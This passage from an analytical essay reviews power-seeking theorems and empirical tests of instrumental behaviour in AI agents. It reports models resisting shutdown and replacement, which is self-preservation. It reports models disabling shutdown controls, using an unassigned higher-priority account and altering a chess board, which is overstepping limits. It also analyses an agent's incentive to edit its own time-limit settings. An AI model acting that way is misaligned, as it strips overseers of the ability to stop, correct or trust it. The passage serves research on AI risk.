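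Ofer answered that the state was meant to be the position of every atom in that world, and then raised a more general objection. Any environment can be given a log that records the agent's actions and affects nothing else. Different sequences of actions then always lead to different states, so the environment becomes a regular tree. By Turner's reasoning, instrumental convergence then disappears, even though adding the log can't make a dangerous agent safe.

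Turner accepted that power becomes equal everywhere once the log is part of the state. But adding the log creates a vast number of new reward functions, nearly all of which depend on the log's contents. The reward functions from the original environment ignore the log and still favour avoiding shutdown as much as before. People's goals for an AI are structured like these original reward functions, so Turner still expected instrumental convergence in practice.

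The screen example illustrates both positions. Logging the buttons changes nothing for an agent whose reward depends only on the picture, and breaking the screen is still best with probability 1/5. The probability rises to 1/2 only if we draw the utility function at random from all functions of the pictures and the log.

Ofer argued that real environments may contain something like a log, such as a camera that films a robot. Turner thought the camera was different, because a destroyed robot has no further actions to film, while the imaginary log keeps recording choices that no longer have any effect. Ofer also suggested giving more weight to reward functions that people are likely to use, especially simple ones. Turner doubted that simplicity was enough, since many simple reward functions depend on the log. The discussion ended without agreement on this.

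Ofer's log shows that a count over all reward functions doesn't measure danger. In reply, Turner restores the conclusion only by assuming something about the rewards people choose. Ofer's first point also holds. A reward for payments could make a manipulative message optimal even if most reward functions wouldn't.

### A reward that depends on the test

The coding agent's transcript is an action log. If the reward could be any function of the transcript, no first step would be favoured, except that continuing would be favoured over stopping. But if the grader only runs the test, the reward depends on the files and nearly everything in the transcript is irrelevant to it, so the structure that Turner described applies again.

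Suppose the agent can either keep or give up its right to edit the folder. If it gives up the right, the files stay as they are and the test keeps failing. If it keeps the right, it can reach many other versions of the files, including some that pass. Because we know the reward, we can see that keeping the right is optimal without counting goals. But the right has no further value once the test passes, and if each step carries a small penalty, the agent should then stop.

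The same reasoning applies to a time limit. Suppose the harness ends the run after 20 steps, and the agent has a 0.5 probability of repairing the program by then. The agent could edit a settings file to get 40 steps, which would raise the probability to 0.75. If the grader only runs the test, the edit is worth 0.25 to this agent, but it would be worth nothing to an agent that is sure to finish within 20 steps.

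A developer could remove the incentive to extend the time limit by making the reward depend on the log, but the grader would have to detect the change, as with tampering.

### Turner's disavowal

Turner once thought the theorems supported a much broader conclusion. In the doctoral dissertation *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. Turner also estimated that, unless the field changed course, there was about a 70% chance that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years.

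In May 2023 Turner added a warning to the essay on the three kinds of utility, saying that its narrow technical claims were correct but that it was "practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner's reasons were that real policies aren't optimal and that reward functions aren't goals, as in the earlier argument about reward. So even if we know which policies are optimal for most reward functions, we don't know what training on one of those functions will produce.

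A critic had made much the same objection in an earlier online discussion. The critic argued that instrumental convergence concerns the goals an agent has learned, which may be distributed very differently from reward functions. For instance, networks might easily learn rules of conduct but rarely learn to plan towards outcomes. Turner defended optimal policies at the time as a natural first step, but later said that not listening had been a serious error.

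Turner still thinks the theorems are informative about an agent that plans with its own utility function. For language models, the question is then whether the network itself represents a goal, rather than what the reward function is, and the evidence for such a goal is still weak.

### Without optimality

Turner and Tadepalli had already dropped the assumption of optimality in 2022. They call a decision procedure retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if any parameter setting that makes it choose the first set can be rearranged into one that makes it choose the second. If each such setting can be rearranged into n distinct settings that favour the second set, and no two of the original settings lead to the same one, then at least n times as many settings favour the second set as the first. In the Pac-Man example n is 2, because the value of death can be swapped with the value of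 either fruit.

The procedure doesn't have to maximise anything. In one of their examples, the procedure takes a number from 1 to 6 as its setting and goes to the ghost only if the number is 1. A procedure that always goes to the ghost is not retargetable, so the theorem does not apply to it.

A training method also has to be good enough to be retargetable. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the older learning algorithm DQN doesn't get out of the first room whichever items earn reward, so changing the rewards can't send it elsewhere. A better explorer that can reach a sword in another room will stay or leave depending on whether the sword is worth more than the key in the first room. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable, and so more likely to produce agents that seek power.

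They consider the result less worrying when a procedure is retargetable over its actions but not over final outcomes. Plain text generation fits this description because a user can get a model to begin its output with almost any word. A coding agent is closer to the worrying case because instructions can direct it to many different results in the world. But the theorem also requires the right symmetry among instructions. A model trained to refuse some requests doesn't respond to all rearrangements alike, and users' requests are not a random sample of possible ones.

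### Dreamland

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) argues that the theorems give little support to predictions of catastrophe. Even if an agent prefers to keep its options open, it may not want this enough to disempower humanity. Similarly, money helps most people achieve their goals, but few people rob banks to get it, because they also care about other things.

Thorstad also objects to treating permutations as a guide to behaviour. Someone who meets an old woman could help her, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most permutations of the correct moral values favour one of the last three, but we can infer very little from this about what a fairly decent person will do. Likewise, the fact that many bad reward functions exist doesn't show that designers will choose one.

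The most direct objection is a counterexample from Thorstad, who replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of every future available elsewhere, and the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. A defender of the theorem can reply that a sensible agent would regard all these states as much like being switched off, but then the number of states no longer determines which option the agent favours. The defender can instead accept that most reward functions favour Dreamland, but then designers have an easy way to keep agents harmless.

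The screen example can be changed into a case like Dreamland. If the agent could make a broken screen show any of 100 shades of grey, breaking it would be best with a probability of 100/104, or 96%. If the reward is the same for all the shades, the probability is 1/5 again. Turner made this point in reply to Ofer, and it works here too. But it requires knowing which states a trained network's goal treats as different, and an MDP doesn't contain that information.

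### When one option has more power than another

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the thesis without assuming an MDP or a reward at each step. He defines an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. If one choice makes available every distribution that another does and more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to take it. If the choice widens the range in every direction, almost every expected-utility maximiser will take it. Gaining money or computing power may come close to widening the range in every direction.

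Most real choices gain some abilities and lose others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all of them and still predict what agents with unknown goals are likely to do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. The other option lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. The expected utilities depend on what the agent wants:

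| The agent's preferences | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome to 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome is worth 0, the others 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| One outcome is worth 1, the others 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers the first option, and one that is hard to please prefers the second. To predict the choice, we need to know which kind of agent is more common.

Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, since the ability to bring about almost any outcome helps with almost any goal. It predicts less where many actors limit one another and seeking power is risky. Today's coding agents are in the second situation, because taking extra permissions may help with a task but may also lead the user to end the run. Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will resemble random ones.

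### Measuring instrumental behaviour

These results don't show how often a trained model will resist shutdown or take resources. A language model might do either without being close to optimal for any simple goal, because it learned from text in which people protect themselves and acquire things.

Early tests used rough proxies for power-seeking. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical review, describes agents that altered the board while playing a strong chess program, especially when told that they couldn't win by normal play. It also describes a study in which models solving mathematics problems sometimes overwrote a command that would shut them down, even when the instructions forbade this. Rajamanoharan and Nanda objected in 2025 that conflicting instructions might explain such results.

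Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for inconsistency instead. They gave 23 models 1,000 scenarios in which a company might replace its AI system with one that scores slightly higher on benchmarks. Each model judged every scenario twice, once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which a model recommended against the replacement when it was the system in use, but in favor when it was the proposed replacement.

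Thirteen of the 23 models had a rate above 40%. Rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for Grok 4 Fast without reasoning. In the role of the current system, models often invented drawbacks to switching that they dismissed in the other role. The bias was strongest when the replacement was less than two percentage points better. More reasoning reduced the bias. For gpt-oss-20b, the rate fell from 69.8% at low reasoning effort to 37.9% at high effort.

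These rates may measure advocacy more than self-preservation. The prompt assigns the role, and a model that argues for whichever side it is on would score 100%. Migliarini and colleagues also used a neutral role, which helps rule out ordinary caution about upgrades but not advocacy. The model's answer also had no effect on whether anyone replaced it.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested agents that could act on files and local services. Each of seven tasks had an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, the agent had to preserve a training run that a cost-control system was about to end. It could save its progress and request an extension, or disable the shutdown controls. In another, the shortcut was to submit a job under a higher-priority account that the agent had not been assigned. Programs checked the final state of the files, so the result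 didn't depend on what the model said about its motives.

Ten models attempted each of seven tasks three times in each of eight versions, for a total of 1,680 runs. They took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%), counting the two versions where the rules allowed it. Two Gemini models accounted for 66.3% of these cases. They took the shortcut in about 17% of their runs, compared with about 2% for the other eight models. Three of the seven tasks accounted for 84.9% of the cases.

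Blocking the official procedure, so that only the shortcut could complete the task, had the largest effect, raising the rate by 15.7 percentage points over the basic version. Telling the model that success was critical had no comparable effect. One would expect the first result if models take such steps because they are useful for the task, much as the coding agent's incentive to extend its time limit depends on whether it needs more time. However, the tasks were short, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues avoid inferring a motive from the action.

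The models were also far from optimal at completing the task. Judging by the totals, they took the shortcut in at most 28% of the runs where the official procedure was blocked, while a policy optimized only for completion would have taken it whenever possible. All ten models faced the same environments and instructions, so the large gap between the Gemini models and the others must come from differences in training or ability. A theorem about the environment's optimal policies does not account for those differences.
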